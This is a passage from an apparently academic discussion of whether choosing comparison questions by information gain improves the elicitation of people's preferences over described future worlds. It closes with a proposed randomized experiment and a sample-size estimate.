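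The guarantee has conditions that matter with human raters. The score must be a weighted sum, and no pair may be an exact tie. The version with the guarantee also has to ask all its chosen questions again at the end, because its confidence bounds don't hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers, but a person might remember their first answers and repeat them.

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the main term for any method with the same guarantee. How close their main term is to that limit depends on how strong the rater's preferences are. If no difference in score exceeds 2, it is within a factor of about 1.2 of the limit. If the largest difference is 10, that factor could be nearly 3,000.

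### When does choosing pay?

Choosing questions by information gain is most likely to beat asking at random when the hypothesis space is small and correct, most pairs in the pool are uninformative, answers are costly, and the designer knows how noisy the answers are.

The first condition is the hardest to meet for described futures. An additive model keeps the space small but is probably wrong, and adding interactions makes the space much larger. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, information gain with a linear model kept its advantage only when interactions were rare. We don't know how rare they are in people's judgments of whole worlds, but the view that welfare is worth little without freedom suggests that at least a few are strong.

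Whether most pairs are uninformative depends on how we make the pool and how much we already know. Suppose each world has twenty yes-or-no attributes, the model is correct, and our initial uncertainty about each weight is a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Two random worlds then differ in about ten attributes.

| What the program knows | Random pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (standard deviation 1 for each weight) | 0.50 bits | 0.62 bits |
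| Each weight fairly well (standard deviation 0.3) | 0.07 bits | 0.21 bits |

At first, the best pair gives only about a quarter more information than a random one, because the program can't yet predict any answer. Later, when it can predict most answers, the best pair gives three times as much information as a random one. It would take roughly 200 random questions to reach this later stage, shown in the second row. A designer who can ask each rater only ten questions therefore learns little more by choosing them than by asking at random.

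The best pairs in this example differ in all twenty attributes, and in the second row they also have nearly equal scores. These would be among the hardest pairs for a person to compare. If raters understood them only half as often as random pairs, the advantage would probably disappear.

If a language model writes the descriptions, the pool could contain hundreds of versions of the same pleasant democracy. The program would then learn almost nothing from most random pairs, and choosing pairs by information gain would help from the start. But the designer could get much of the same benefit by removing the near copies and then asking at random.

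Described futures clearly meet the third condition, because they take so long to read. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the program can work out the best next question for each answer while the rater is reading, and the rater doesn't have to wait.

The fourth condition is not met at the start, because nobody knows how noisy a new rater will be. Repeating questions can provide an estimate, but it uses up part of the budget. The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. If people reweigh their values with each question, the simulations give little reason to expect an improvement over random questions.

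### An experiment with people

Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both chosen and random comparisons. For described futures, an easy first step would be to reuse stored answers. In a pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people each answered 100 random questions about a robot, and the program then selected which of these answers to learn from. A similar test with described futures would show whether the hypothesis space and the response model are good enough for choosing questions to help. It couldn't show whether a sequence of chosen questions changes how people answer, because everyone would have answered random ones.

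A full experiment would need to ask different people different questions. It could describe worlds by eight yes-or-no attributes in about 80 words each, with every attribute stated. This gives 256 worlds and 32,640 pairs. An additive model has eight weights, and adding every interaction between two attributes brings the total to 36. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Divide the participants at random into four groups.
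2. Ask each person 40 questions. The first group gets random pairs. The second gets pairs chosen by information gain under the additive model, and the third gets pairs chosen the same way under the model with interactions. Everyone in the fourth group gets the same balanced set of pairs, fixed in advance.
3. A week later, ask everyone the same 30 test questions, drawn at random, and repeat ten of them later in the session.
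4. Fit both models to each person's first 10, 20 and 40 answers, whichever group they were in.
5. Compare how well the fitted models predict the test answers.

The repeated questions show the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people give the same answer to a repeated question 82 per cent of the time, each answer matches their usual choice about 90 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only about 90 per cent of answers correctly.

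The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the models predict about 75 per cent of the test answers, and accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, on top of the chance variation from which 30 questions each person gets. An experiment with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would then need about 80 people per group. For a 3-point difference, it would need about 220 per group, or 880 people across four groups.

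Fitting both models to every group's answers would help explain the result. If the second group's questions do better than random ones under the additive model but worse under the model with interactions, they were too narrow to correct the additive model's mistakes. If the fixed set does as well as the chosen questions, the benefit comes from asking balanced questions, and the program doesn't need to adapt them to each person.

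The test answers would show whether the questioning had changed people. Because people are assigned to the four groups at random, the groups should give the same answers on average to the same 30 questions. If the groups with chosen questions answer differently by more than chance would explain, the questions have influenced the values they were meant to measure, and higher accuracy in those groups would not be enough to recommend the method.
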